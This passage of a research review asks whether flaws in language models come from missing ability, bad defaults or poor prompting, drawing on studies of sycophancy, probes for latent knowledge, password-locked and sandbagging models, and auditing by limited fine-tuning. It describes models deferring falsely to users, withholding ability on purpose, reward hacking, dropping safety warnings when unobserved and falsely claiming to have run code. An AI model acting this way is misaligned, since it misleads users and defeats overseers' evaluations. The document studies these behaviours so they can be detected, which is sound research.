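This complicates the idea that the model has the right answer throughout and writes its reasoning to please the user, because that decision should be easy to detect before the reasoning starts. In the tsunami example, the model seems to have started with the right answer and then written reasoning that made the wrong one more probable, so by the end it was no longer holding back a correct answer. Similarly, GPT-4 answered that a number was not prime and then gave false factors to support that answer. A neutral question can show that a model had the right answer beforehand, but not that this answer was still its best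 guess when it replied.

The prompt may still create much of the tendency. Duszenko sampled replies with some randomness, so the same prompt could produce either answer. If a prompt produces sycophancy 40 per cent of the time, even a perfect measure of that tendency couldn't predict a particular reply. The knowledge check was also looser than Chen and colleagues'. A question passed if the model answered it correctly in more than half of ten neutral attempts, so the model could be wrong in four of them, without any pressure, and still pass.

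Duszenko nevertheless suspects that the models actively suppress what they know. The main evidence is that probes distinguished sycophantic anchors from neutral sentences more easily than they distinguished sentences that committed a model to the right answer. The difference was 13.5 percentage points in the Llama-based model but only 3 to 6 in the others. Wording may explain some of it, since "user" appeared ten times as often in the sycophantic anchors. In one model, a classifier given only the words did better than the probe. Suppression could also happen at the anchor itself, which would be consistent with a gradual build-up.

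### What steering changed

If only a habit keeps a model from giving the right answer, weakening that habit should restore the answer. Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) tested this on two small models in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*. Each model answered questions about common misconceptions, and the user then replied, "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" The researchers trained a probe on every attention head and steered the heads with the most accurate probes away from sycophancy. All figures in the table are percentages.

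| | Gemma-3-4B, before | Gemma-3-4B, steered | Llama-3.2-3B, before | Llama-3.2-3B, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right first answers that became wrong | 40.7 | 34.4 | 51.7 | 25.0 |
| First answers that were right | 52.4 | 54.8 | 51.8 | 51.2 |
| Second answers that were right | 42.6 | 53.6 | 37.2 | 49.3 |

Under the Codex test, editing a model's internals can provide evidence of an ability, so the answers that Llama stopped abandoning are evidence against a capability failure. But only part of the improvement came from the sycophancy direction. Steering the same kind of component in a random direction reduced Llama's rate to 42.7 per cent, about a third of the full effect, though it made Gemma slightly worse. A system prompt telling the model to stay truthful reduced Llama's rate to 37.5 per cent and left Gemma's unchanged. Steering also transferred unevenly to other question sets. On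 one, it lowered Gemma's rate only from 52.4 to 51.5 per cent, and on another, the system prompt helped Llama about as much as steering did.

First answers were about as accurate after steering as before. Stronger steering moved the models' outputs further from normal, and steering several layers of another component, the MLP, sometimes produced gibberish. Judging by the figures in the table, both models still corrected mistakes after steering, so neither had simply stopped changing its answers. Gemma turned a wrong first answer into a right one on about 11.5 per cent of all questions before steering and about 17.6 per cent afterwards. Llama's share fell slightly, from 12.2 to 10.9 per cent.

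### When the user's claim is evidence

All these studies treat a change of answer as a fault, but people usually have some reason for what they say, so a user's claim is also evidence. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, allow for this by calling a reply sycophantic only if the user gives a cue, the reply shifts towards it, and the shift makes the reply less sound. Revising an answer because of new evidence does not meet the last condition.

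Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) go further in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, arguing that factual sycophancy is this useful process misfiring. They gave GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 questions that each model had answered correctly, and added a claim supporting a wrong answer. The models followed the claim far more often when it came from an expert or a textbook than from the user. They also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better track record. When the user and a more trustworthy source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer sided with the source more often than with the user.

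It made little difference whether the models expected the user or only a private grader to see the answer. This is evidence against the models deliberately trying to win the user's approval. It is weaker evidence against a trained habit, which could continue even when the user won't see the answer.

Models that deferred less to users also accepted less good evidence. When users suggested a mixture of right and wrong answers, Opus 5 adopted 21 per cent of them and Sonnet 5 adopted 78 per cent. When the suggestions came from a credible source, the figures were 27 and 98 per cent. In two small open models, Shapira and colleagues set to zero the 1,000 weights that contributed most to sycophancy. The models then deferred less to users, but they also accepted fewer valid corrections from reliable sources. The change had no consistent effect on excessive praise or validation, which supports the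 separation Vennemeyer and colleagues found.

How much a claim should count depends on the user's reliability and the model's confidence. Suppose a model gives helium a probability of 90 per cent and hydrogen 5 per cent, and the user says hydrogen. If the user is right on a fraction r of such questions, and mistakes fall evenly on the three wrong options, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of hydrogen against helium by

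3r/(1 − r).

If the user is guessing, r is 0.25 and the odds don't change. If the user is right half the time, the odds of hydrogen against helium rise from 1:18 to 1:6, which still strongly favours helium. The model should switch only if r is above about 0.86. But if it had started with 40 per cent for helium and 35 per cent for hydrogen, any r above 0.28 would justify switching. The updating defence therefore works for hesitant answers and mostly fails for confident ones. Screening for right answers doesn't separate hesitant answers from confident ones, because it checks which option the model prefers but not by how much.

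One way to isolate deference is to attribute the same opinion to someone else. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) asked models for probabilities in uncertain cases, such as how a negotiation would end. The prompt included no opinion, a prediction from a named third party, or the same prediction from the user. The table gives the shifts in log-odds. A shift of 0.62 would move an even chance to 65 per cent, and 0.08 would move it to 52 per cent.

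| Model | Shift for a third party's opinion | Further shift when the opinion is the user's |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | +0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.26 | +0.35 |
| Phi-4 14B | +0.18 | +0.20 |
| GPT-4o-mini | +0.32 | +0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.08 | +0.07 |

About four-fifths of GPT-4o-mini's shift would have occurred no matter whose opinion it was given, while Llama shifted only when the opinion was the user's. Atwell and colleagues also used Bayes' rule to calculate what each model should have concluded from its own stated probabilities. However, that calculation includes only the facts of the case, so it doesn't show how far an opinion should have shifted the model.

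A fuller study could combine these designs by recording the model's confidence under a neutral prompt, telling it how often the user is right, and attributing the same claim to a stranger with the same record. Any extra shift in confidence for the user would be deference, and any shift beyond Bayes' rule for both would be general gullibility. The study would also need to include right suggestions on questions the model first got wrong. If a remedy makes the model adopt fewer right and wrong suggestions alike, it has probably only raised the model's threshold for accepting them. A better remedy would improve the model's ability to tell right suggestions from wrong ones.

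Such a study should also let the model write more than an answer letter, which Shapira and colleagues did not allow. A model that adopts the user's answer could then add that it would otherwise have chosen a different one. The user would benefit from knowing that even when the update is reasonable.

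## Evidence from inside the model

Asking a model neutral questions before a task, or having it review its output afterwards, does not show whether the knowledge was present and usable while the model was writing the flawed output. Researchers who have the model's weights can look for that knowledge more directly by recording the model's activations as it writes.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

Latent knowledge is information that a model holds internally but does not state in its output. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) use an imaginary vault to illustrate why this information is hard to extract. An AI system guards a diamond in the vault. It predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, then carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. One sequence might let a thief take the diamond while the camera shows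 a fake picture of it. To predict that video accurately, the model must represent the tampering somewhere, but people watching the video won't see it.

One remedy would be to train a "reporter" that answers questions using the model's internal state, but people can supply reliable training answers only for situations simple enough to check. Two very different reporters would do equally well on those: a "direct translator", which puts what the model has represented into words, and a "human simulator", which works out what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ only when the video fools people, and in those cases nobody has reliable answers to train on.

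A probe is a very simple reporter. To train one, a researcher collects statements known to be true or false, runs each through the model, and records the activations at one layer and one token as a list of numbers, h. Logistic regression then finds a list of weights w and a constant b that make

P(true) = 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + b))

high for the true statements and low for the false ones. The model's own weights don't change. The researcher then tests the probe on new statements, ideally of a different kind, and usually reports the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, report that models' internal states contain much more information about the truth of their outputs than researchers had recognized.

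### Models trained to err on cue

To test whether a probe finds latent knowledge, researchers need a model that has the right answer but gives a wrong one. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) made 96 such models by fine-tuning eight open models separately on each of 12 sets of two-option questions. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic error when it contained Bob. In the addition set, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. In the geography set, Bob places a city in the northern hemisphere if its longitude is above zero.

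Mallen and colleagues trained probes only on Alice's prompts. There the truth and the model's output coincide, so a probe could learn to predict either. Bob's prompts separate them. To score the probes, they calculated

(probe − floor)/(ceiling − floor),

where each term is an area under the ROC curve. The floor is how well Bob's answers, read from the last layer, track the truth, and the ceiling is how well Alice's do. A score of 1 means that the probe tracks the truth in Bob's prompts as well as in Alice's. The best method scored 0.89. When the probes learned only from Alice's easy questions and faced Bob's hard ones, the floor was 0.53, the ceiling 0.87 and the best probe 0.79, which is about three-quarters of the way up.

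Probes on middle layers usually tracked the truth, while those on later layers sometimes followed Bob's wrong answers. Mallen and colleagues also trained a detector of unusual activity, using only Alice's easy questions as examples of normal activity. It separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an area under the ROC curve of 0.95. It did less well on datasets where the models had barely learned Bob's errors, so it was probably responding to more than the name in the prompt.

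These experiments show that a disposition failure can exist, because training made the models give wrong answers while the right ones could still be read from inside them. They are weak evidence of how often ordinary flaws arise this way, because the same training also taught each model to answer correctly for Alice. The training was also light, adjusting only a small set of added weights. When Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned the full models instead, the best method's score on Bob's hard questions fell from 0.76 to 0.69.

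To reproduce some of Bob's errors, a model also has to know the right answer. It can't tell that a sum's first digit is one too high without working out the sum. But it can apply the longitude rule without knowing the hemisphere, and the best probe scored higher on that task (0.92) than on addition (0.81).

A later project, *Eliciting secret knowledge from language models*, trains models to use a piece of knowledge but deny having it, then compares ways of uncovering it with and without access to the models' internals. Mallen and colleagues suggest training a probe on programs whose security researchers can verify, then using it on harder programs that a model writes after learning from insecure examples.

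### Answers that a model can rank but not write

Nobody trained the models in Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues' *Inside-Out* (2025) to give wrong answers. The study measures knowledge of a fact by whether a model ranks right answers above wrong ones. For each question, the researchers pair every right answer with every plausible wrong one, and define

K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher)/(all pairs).

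The external scores come from the model's token probabilities, namely the probability of writing the answer and the probability of replying "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The internal score comes from a probe on the model's activations. If the internal score gives a clearly higher K than every external score, the model has hidden knowledge.

Gekhman and colleagues tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the reference answer if it was missing. One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares the name B58 with a BMW engine. The table shows Gemma-2-9B's scores.

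| Answer | Probability of writing it | Probability of judging it true | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Across all the questions, K was on average 40 per cent higher with the probe than with the best external score. The difference was 57 per cent for Gemma and 14 per cent for Llama. The best external score was always the probability of judging an answer true, so the models could also verify answers better than they could produce them.

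On 9 per cent of questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong one, although the model had not written a right answer in 1,000 attempts. The share was 7.2 per cent when counting only cases where the model also gave the reference answer a probability below 1 per cent. The model's usual answer was right on 21.2 per cent of questions, and choosing the sample with the highest probe score raised accuracy only to 23.7 per cent. Accuracy would have reached 32.0 per cent if the reference answer had always been among the samples.

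These cases support the capability explanation because the model can use its knowledge only after someone else supplies the answer. The other two explanations require the model to be able to produce the right answer, but here repeated sampling almost never produced it. GPT 5.4 was likewise much better at checking old basketball scores than at recalling them.

A model can also have hidden knowledge of an answer without recognizing that answer as correct. Asked about each answer in turn, Gemma would have been as likely to endorse "BMW Group" as "Volvo Buses". The probe ranked the candidates perfectly, but it scored even the top one below one half, so it would have rejected all of them if used to judge each one separately.

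However, a thousand samples from one prompt don't show that every prompt would fail. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 open models the first token of the right answer and let them continue. For answers of at least two tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model.

Some of that comes from the hint itself, since anyone told that the host of the 1900 Olympics begins with "P" might guess Paris. Sok and colleagues therefore compared right starts with wrong starts that fit the same type of answer and that the model had considered about equally likely. The four models they tested continued the right start more confidently in 60 to 67 per cent of cases, which is modest evidence of recognition, since chance is 50 per cent. When the researchers searched 36 possible first characters without using the right answer, Llama-3.1-8B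 gained little because it was usually more confident in its own wrong start.

Written reasoning reached many of the same answers without a hint. For 77 per cent of the errors that the first token corrected in Llama-3.1-8B, and 62 per cent in the 70-billion-parameter version, at least one of 16 sampled chains of thought also reached the right answer, though the model would still have to pick that answer out from the others.

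*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5. The models had encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts tested but failed to recall 26 to 34 per cent of them directly. With thinking turned on, they still failed on 11 to 12 per cent, so more than half of the direct failures were elicitation failures. The remaining failures are more likely to be capability failures, though a different request might recover some of those facts too.

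### Decodable is not the same as usable

A successful probe shows that a researcher with labelled examples can extract information from a model's activations, but the model may not use that information or be able to put it into words. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) studied what four open models represent about a request before they begin to answer it. The researchers classified each request by whether it needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it changes something in the world, such as a booking.

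Probes trained on 1,600 labelled requests got all three properties right for 92.5 to 94.8 per cent of 920 new ones. When the probed models had to classify the requests in words, given definitions and four examples, they got 54.3 to 69.5 per cent right. The probes were 25 to 38 percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers.

Ordinary text classifiers, which saw the requests but nothing from inside these models, scored 83.3 to 86.0 per cent. The best of them also beat the models' verbal answers by 17 to 32 points. Most of the gap can therefore be explained without assuming that the models knew answers they couldn't say. A likely reason is that a classifier can learn the researchers' labelling criteria much more thoroughly from 1,600 labelled examples than a model can from a definition and four examples.

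The probes detected something beyond obvious wording. Choo and colleagues wrote 220 requests with misleading cues. One asks how many cables are listed in a report titled "Current Stock". The title suggests a need to look up live data, but the request already includes the number. The probes scored 58 to 62 per cent on this set, compared with 36 to 39 per cent for the text classifiers. The probes still scored at least 30 points lower than on the main test, so their success there probably depended partly on wording too.

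A probe for insecure code would have the same problem. A model that has processed a program carries information about its text, so the probe could identify an unguarded `malloc` from the multiplication and the lack of an `if` before it. Its success wouldn't show that the model had represented the danger.

### Controls for a probe

Choo's text classifiers are one necessary control. Another is to check the model's output probabilities, which may already contain what the probe finds. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, but the model answered "yes" every time. A probe ranked a valid conclusion above an invalid one 96 per cent of the time, which looks like hidden knowledge.

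However, the difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" ranked them correctly 89 per cent of the time, without any probe. The score for "yes" was always higher, so the model always answered "yes". In signal detection terms, it had good sensitivity but an extreme criterion. Moving the threshold by a single fitted number raised accuracy from 50 to 81 per cent, and four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect. Most of the failure was therefore one of elicitation. The bias towards "yes" was already present after pre-training, so later training did not create it.

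In the versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the probe's advantage over the output scores shrank to about one percentage point. Villuri and colleagues argue that most of what researchers call hidden knowledge is already in the output probabilities. This is a good objection to any study that compares a probe only with a model's stated verdicts, but a weaker one to Gekhman's result, because K depends on how the answers to a question are ranked, and moving a threshold doesn't change the ranking.

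Test items should also rule out shortcuts. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, a probe could still pick out valid conclusions 82 per cent of the time, apparently because many invalid ones sounded implausible. When the invalid conclusions kept the same words but swapped who did what, the figure fell to 59 per cent without the premises but stayed at 92 per cent with them. This gap is much better evidence that the model had related the conclusion to its premises.

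A sound probe should also score low when the model lacks the information. On a task of following four to six moves across a grid, the same small model again always answered "yes", but this time the probe reached only 58 per cent and the output scores 54. The model probably hadn't worked out the position at all, which would be a capability failure. But a probe of this kind can miss information stored in a more complicated form, so a low score doesn't prove that the information is absent.

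### Interventions that would show use

Even with these controls, a probe shows only a correlation. To test whether a model uses the information, researchers have to change it and see whether the output changes. They can steer the model along the probe's direction, remove that direction, or copy in its value from another prompt. They should also try a random direction, as in Genadi and colleagues' work on sycophancy, which should have much less effect. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) cites work by Marks and Tegmark in which changing activations along a true-or-false direction flipped models' outputs.

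The direction in a model's activations that best predicts whether a statement is true may not be one the model uses. Mallen and colleagues compared probes fitted by logistic regression with simpler probes based on the difference between the average activations for true and false statements. Both recovered the truth about equally well on Bob's hard questions, but the simpler probes' directions had far more influence on what the models wrote.

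Intervention experiments can also change our view of what a probe measures. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) disrupted several parts of the models' processing and found that the parts needed for true answers were also needed for false answers based on familiar associations. It concludes that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, not whether the result is true. A probe that separates facts from wild guesses might therefore miss a confident mistake. Answering "BMW" because of the B58 engine looks like this type of mistake, although Gekhman's probe ranked it below both right answers.

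Researchers could apply these methods to the unguarded `malloc` by training a probe on finished programs, some with the necessary check and some without, and applying it while the model writes the allocation size. If the probe did no better than a text classifier, the model might not be representing the danger at that point, which would favour a capability failure. If it did better, they could strengthen the signal and see whether the model added the check. Adding it where it was needed would show that the model had the ability but didn't use it in its ordinary output. If checks appeared everywhere, the intervention would only have made the model more cautious. If nothing changed, the probe might be detecting information that the model can't use, which in practice is also a capability failure.

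### Whether a model can report its own knowledge

Asking models about their internal states would be much easier than training probes, if models could inspect those states. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested whether they can, using grammar, where a model's token probabilities directly measure what it has learned. For pairs such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps", they compared the probabilities a model gave the two sentences. Separately, they asked the model which sentence was better English and measured how strongly it preferred one reply to the other.

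A model's replies can match its probabilities without introspection, because any two competent models will agree about most sentences. Song and colleagues therefore checked whether a model's replies matched its own probabilities better than they matched those of a very similar model, such as a copy trained from a different random starting point. They found no such advantage across 21 open models with up to 405 billion parameters. The correlation between replies and probabilities never exceeded 0.25 in the grammar test, which used sentence pairs on which the models disagreed. They also found no advantage in a second experiment, on predicting the next word.

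The models did well by both measures, so they could answer questions about grammar, but they didn't seem to do so using the probabilities they use when writing. A model asked whether it knew about a flaw might also give a sensible reply without any access to its state at the time, which is another reason to be cautious about agents' later admissions. But this is a null result for open models without special training, and Song and colleagues accept that larger commercial models might do better.

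The 2026 evidence on this is indirect and mixed. The poor verbal answers in Choo's study fit with Song's result, though Choo's questions were about the request, not the model. But in Villuri's larger models, nearly all the information the probe could find about a conclusion also appeared in the model's answer. A model can evidently use a judgment in its output whether or not it can report how it reached that judgment.

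Anthropic's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* provides more direct evidence against a complete lack of introspection. Researchers added the activation pattern for a concept, such as text in capitals, while asking the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time at the best layer and strength, with no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. With the usual correction for a rate of zero, sensitivity (d') and criterion (c) are both about 1.7, which means the models could tell the two conditions apart fairly well but rarely reported an injection. However, noticing an artificial pattern is a different task from noticing that a line of code is unsafe.

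Another Anthropic experiment bears more directly on what a model knew when it wrote something. The researchers put an out-of-place word, "bread", into Opus 4.1's reply and asked about it. The model said the word was an accident. When they also added the pattern for "bread" to its activations from before the word appeared, the model accepted the word as intended. Its account of an earlier output therefore depended partly on its earlier internal state, not only on the text. The model hadn't chosen the word in either case, so an account can draw on a real internal state and still be false.

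## Small interventions as a test of the three explanations

If a small change gets a model to avoid a flaw, that is more convincing evidence that the model already had the ability than its own account or a probe result. A model's account of what it knew can be false, and a probe can find information that the model can't use. The smaller the change, the less likely it is to have supplied the ability.

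### Six steps, from a plain request to long training

A researcher can try changes in order of size and see where the flaw disappears:

1. Make the ordinary request in several neutral wordings, and sample each one many times.
2. Give an explicit instruction, first by describing the situation more fully and then by naming the flaw.
3. Use self-filtering on the model's samples.
4. Put a few worked examples without the flaw in the prompt.
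5. Fine-tune the model on a few such examples.
6. Train it extensively, on thousands of examples or with reinforcement learning.

The first step needs more than one wording. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that a model can answer a paraphrase correctly after getting the original question wrong, and that this matters most for models of middling accuracy. But extra attempts also raise the chance of a lucky right answer. A model guessing among four options would get at least one of five wordings right 76 per cent of the time, so the fair comparison is with five samples of the original wording.

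Repeated sampling also helps predict what fine-tuning will do. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) describes teaching a model the identifiers of terms in the Gene Ontology, a catalogue of gene functions. Fine-tuning on some terms also led the model to get 5.8 per cent of the others right. These were concentrated among terms whose identifiers the model had produced at least once in deliberately varied sampling before the training.

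An instruction can supply the ability a model lacks. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) say that a model possesses a capability if some "reasonable" prompt brings it out without effectively providing it. For translating French words, asking the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting in a French–English dictionary is not.

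The table shows what each explanation predicts. The last column marks where a result can't separate two of them.

| Step | Capability failure | Disposition failure | Elicitation failure | Same prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral request | Flaw persists in all wordings | Flaw persists in most samples, whatever the wording | Flaw may depend on the wording | Capability and disposition |
| Explicit instruction | Little change | Little change if the habit is strong, fewer flaws if it is weak | Flaw mostly disappears | Capability and strong disposition; elicitation and weak disposition |
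| Self-filtering | Few or no sound samples to keep | Works if some samples are sound | Works if some samples are sound | Disposition and elicitation |
| Worked examples in the prompt | Little change on new kinds of task | Fewer flaws | Fewer flaws | Disposition and elicitation |
| Fine-tuning on few examples | Little change on new kinds of task | Large improvement without a special request | Large improvement without a special request | Disposition and elicitation |
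| Extensive training | Gradual improvement, if any | Improves early, then levels off | Improves early, then levels off | Disposition and elicitation |

In the table, a capability failure means that the model can never avoid the flaw. A model that sometimes avoids it will produce some sound samples, so self-filtering may help it too.

Fine-tuning on a few examples is the best test of a capability failure, but it can't distinguish a bad default from a poor request. Distinguishing those two depends on the first two steps and on a judgment about what the original request already required.

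The last step is informative only if the researcher tracks how the model improves. A good score after enough training is consistent with all three explanations, so the final score alone is weak evidence of what the model could do beforehand.

### Measuring how much the training taught

Counting examples is a crude way to measure how small an intervention is. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose counting bits instead. Leike and Roger are among the co-authors. The loss on an example is −log₂ of the probability that the model gave to the right answer, so a probability of one half costs 1 bit and a probability of 93 per cent costs about 0.1 bit. Excess description length, or EDL, is

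EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L,

where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i just before the model learns from it, and L is the trained model's average loss on new examples. The sum measures how much the examples surprised the model as it went through them. Subtracting n × L removes the surprise that would remain even after training. The difference estimates how much generally useful information the model absorbed from the examples.

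Suppose two models each train on 100 examples and finish with a loss of 0.1 bit on new ones. These figures are invented:

| | Quick model | Slow model |
|---|---|---|
| Loss during training | 1 bit for five examples, then 0.1 | Falls evenly from 1 bit to 0.1 |
| Sum of losses | 5 × 1 + 95 × 0.1 = 14.5 | 100 × 0.55 = 55 |
| Minus 100 × 0.1 | 10 | 10 |
| EDL | 4.5 bits | about 45 bits |

The final scores are identical, but the slow model had to absorb ten times as much information. EDL per example also changes in opposite directions for the two models as the training set doubles from 50 to 100 examples. The quick model's EDL is 4.5 bits at both sizes, so its EDL per example halves from 0.09 to 0.045. After 50 examples, the slow model would have had a loss of 0.55 and an EDL of about 11 bits, so its EDL per example doubles from about 0.22 to 0.45. Donoway and colleagues associate a steady fall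 in EDL per example with elicitation, where the model already had most of the ability, and a rising phase with teaching.

Their paper is theoretical, but it previews results from a companion study. When models were taught a skill such as multiplication beforehand, training on a later task became elicitation rather than teaching, and the information it needed fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. *Bits That Count*, an empirical study of EDL presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, reports that a few bits from a single example are often enough to elicit a large part of a model's best performance. Reaching comparable performance by teaching took orders of magnitude more information. An earlier study, *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, limited the number of weights trained rather than the number of examples. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights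 closed up to half of the gap between a pre-trained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95 per cent of it.

EDL is easy to misread because part of any early drop in loss may come from learning a format, such as starting with "The answer is", rather than the ability under test. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the tokens that contain the answer.

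A single example can also carry a lot of information. If a model assigns equal probability to 1,024 rules and the first example fits only one of them, that example removes 10 bits of uncertainty, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. This helps explain why elicitation can be quick. A model asked "What is 2 + 2?" might reply "4", "2 × 2" or "a simple addition problem", and one example shows which kind of reply the user wants. But it also means that an intervention with only one example isn't necessarily small, especially if the example is a long program.

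A model can also learn slowly for reasons other than inability. If a task depends on 50 separate precautions and each example shows one of them at random, a model will need about 225 examples on average to see them all, however easy each one is. A low EDL is evidence of ability only if performance also improves. Random labels, for example, give an EDL near zero because there is nothing to learn from them.

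EDL also depends on the training method, so comparisons need the same settings throughout. More importantly, EDL addresses only whether the model already had the ability, so a low EDL could result from either a bad default or a poor request.

### Recovering an ability known to be there

To test whether fine-tuning reliably reveals hidden abilities, researchers need models known to have an ability they don't show. Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues made such models by training them to do a task well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the ability without using the password.

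In programming and mathematics, a single correct demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a single letter contains much less information than a full solution. Demonstrations from one subject area also usually restored performance in others where the model had been trained to underperform.

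Recovery failed, or was only partial, in several situations:

- When the demonstrations came from a weaker model and were often wrong, performance stayed below the hidden level, however many there were.
- When the task was to explain a bug in a program, performance stayed well below the hidden level even with good reference explanations, probably because the model couldn't imitate them closely. Explanations in a style it could already produce brought almost full recovery.
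- When the demonstrations came from an area where the model had never been trained to underperform, they helped little.
- When reinforcement learning replaced demonstrations, it recovered most of the programming ability but did worse on mathematics. The model's visible answers were so poor that it seldom produced a right one to reward.

Failing to recover an ability is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks it, unless the demonstrations are correct, cover the task itself and are close to what the model would write. As a control, Greenblatt and colleagues also fine-tuned on the weaker model's answers. This slightly improved performance on two of the four tasks, so some improvement may come from the training itself rather than from the quality of the examples.

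These models may also be unusually easy to unlock, because they had practised the good answers before light training hid them. In a toy task with very small networks, models that had learned the split behaviour from the start needed two to four times as much data to unlock. A habit from pre-training, such as omitting an overflow check, may also take more data to change. In a post about the work, Roger and Greenblatt say that password-locked models are not an especially good model of ordinary elicitation failures, where nobody has deliberately hidden the ability.

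Hofstätter and colleagues compared more techniques on models of this kind in *The Elicitation Game* (2025). Fine-tuning worked best, worked examples in the prompt did reasonably well, and steering the activations didn't work, so a model that doesn't respond to steering may still have the ability.

### When someone is trying to withhold the ability

Later studies made the test harder by having one team train models to underperform and another try to identify them. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave the second team five models, some of which did worse on certain tests than they could. Using prompts, transcripts and probes, the team classified one of the five correctly. When it could also train the models, it classified two correctly.

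Training was much better at recovering the ability than at identifying which models had withheld it. Training on one correct demonstration of the test task restored full performance in every underperforming model, while prompting was unreliable. But the demonstration sometimes improved the honest models too. An improvement shows that better performance was easy to elicit, but an unclear request could still have caused the earlier poor performance.

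The demonstrations in that study came from a stronger model, which won't always exist. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision*, presented at ICML in 2026, tested training with a supervisor weaker than the model. Demonstrations followed by reinforcement learning could reliably recover the withheld ability. According to a summary by MATS, a research fellowship programme, reinforcement learning alone nearly always led to reward hacking, and demonstrations alone fell short when the supervisor was much weaker. The method also depended on the model being unable to tell training from real use. If it could tell them apart, it might do well in training and then underperform again afterwards.

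### Training a model towards the flaw

These experiments all train a model to do better, whereas Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, train a model on blatant examples of a bad behaviour while letting only a small share of the trainable weights change. A model that already tends towards the behaviour should pick it up more readily than one that doesn't. This tests disposition more directly, because all the models can produce the behaviour.

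The researchers first made five models with hidden faults and five controls. One faulty model, for example, left out warnings about clear dangers only when the prompt indicated that nobody would review its reply. Ten kinds of adversarial prompt failed to distinguish the faulty models from the controls. After 5 per cent of their weights were trained on 450 examples, each faulty model showed its fault more than its control did. Training all the weights removed most of the difference, because any model can learn the behaviour if enough of its weights can change.

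The method also worked on a fault that nobody had deliberately introduced. An earlier search had found prompts that led Qwen3.6-35B to claim it had run code when it hadn't, but none that led it to lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. When only 5 per cent of the weights could change, training on false claims about running code had 64 per cent of the effect of training all the weights, compared with zero per cent for the other two behaviours.

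In the Qwen comparison, false claims about code may look natural only because abuse and drug advice are unusually hard to teach. Developers probably train models firmly against both. A test on Gemma-3-27B avoids this problem by using harmless controls. Teaching Gemma to express distress, which it is known to do in long conversations, took a smaller share of its weights than teaching it to answer in Greek or mention birds constantly. Still, some behaviours can be harder to teach for reasons unrelated to any existing tendency. Kane and colleagues also haven't compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

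### Comparing one model with another

Another test, which needs no intervention, is to compare models. If a flaw comes from a general lack of ability, stronger models should have it less often. If two models are about equally capable but one has the flaw far more often, their defaults may explain the difference.

Harfi, Salimi and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *ProactBench*, a test of whether models act on needs that users imply but don't state. The hardest part comes after the user's task is finished. In one conversation, a user who had been planning an art installation signed off by mentioning that the car still needed loading. GPT-5.5 replied with a packing list based on equipment mentioned earlier. Qwen3.5-397B praised the plan and wished the user luck, which counts as a failure.

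GPT-5.5 passed 37.2 per cent of these end-of-task tests, and 14 of the 16 models passed fewer than 20 per cent. Kimi K2.6 passed only 7.4 per cent, although it beat GPT-5.5 on one standard programming benchmark and came close on another. Across all 16 models, scores on six standard benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.83 with one another but 0.51 with the end-of-task score. Harfi and colleagues conclude that the shortfall is "a behavioural default, not a capability ceiling".

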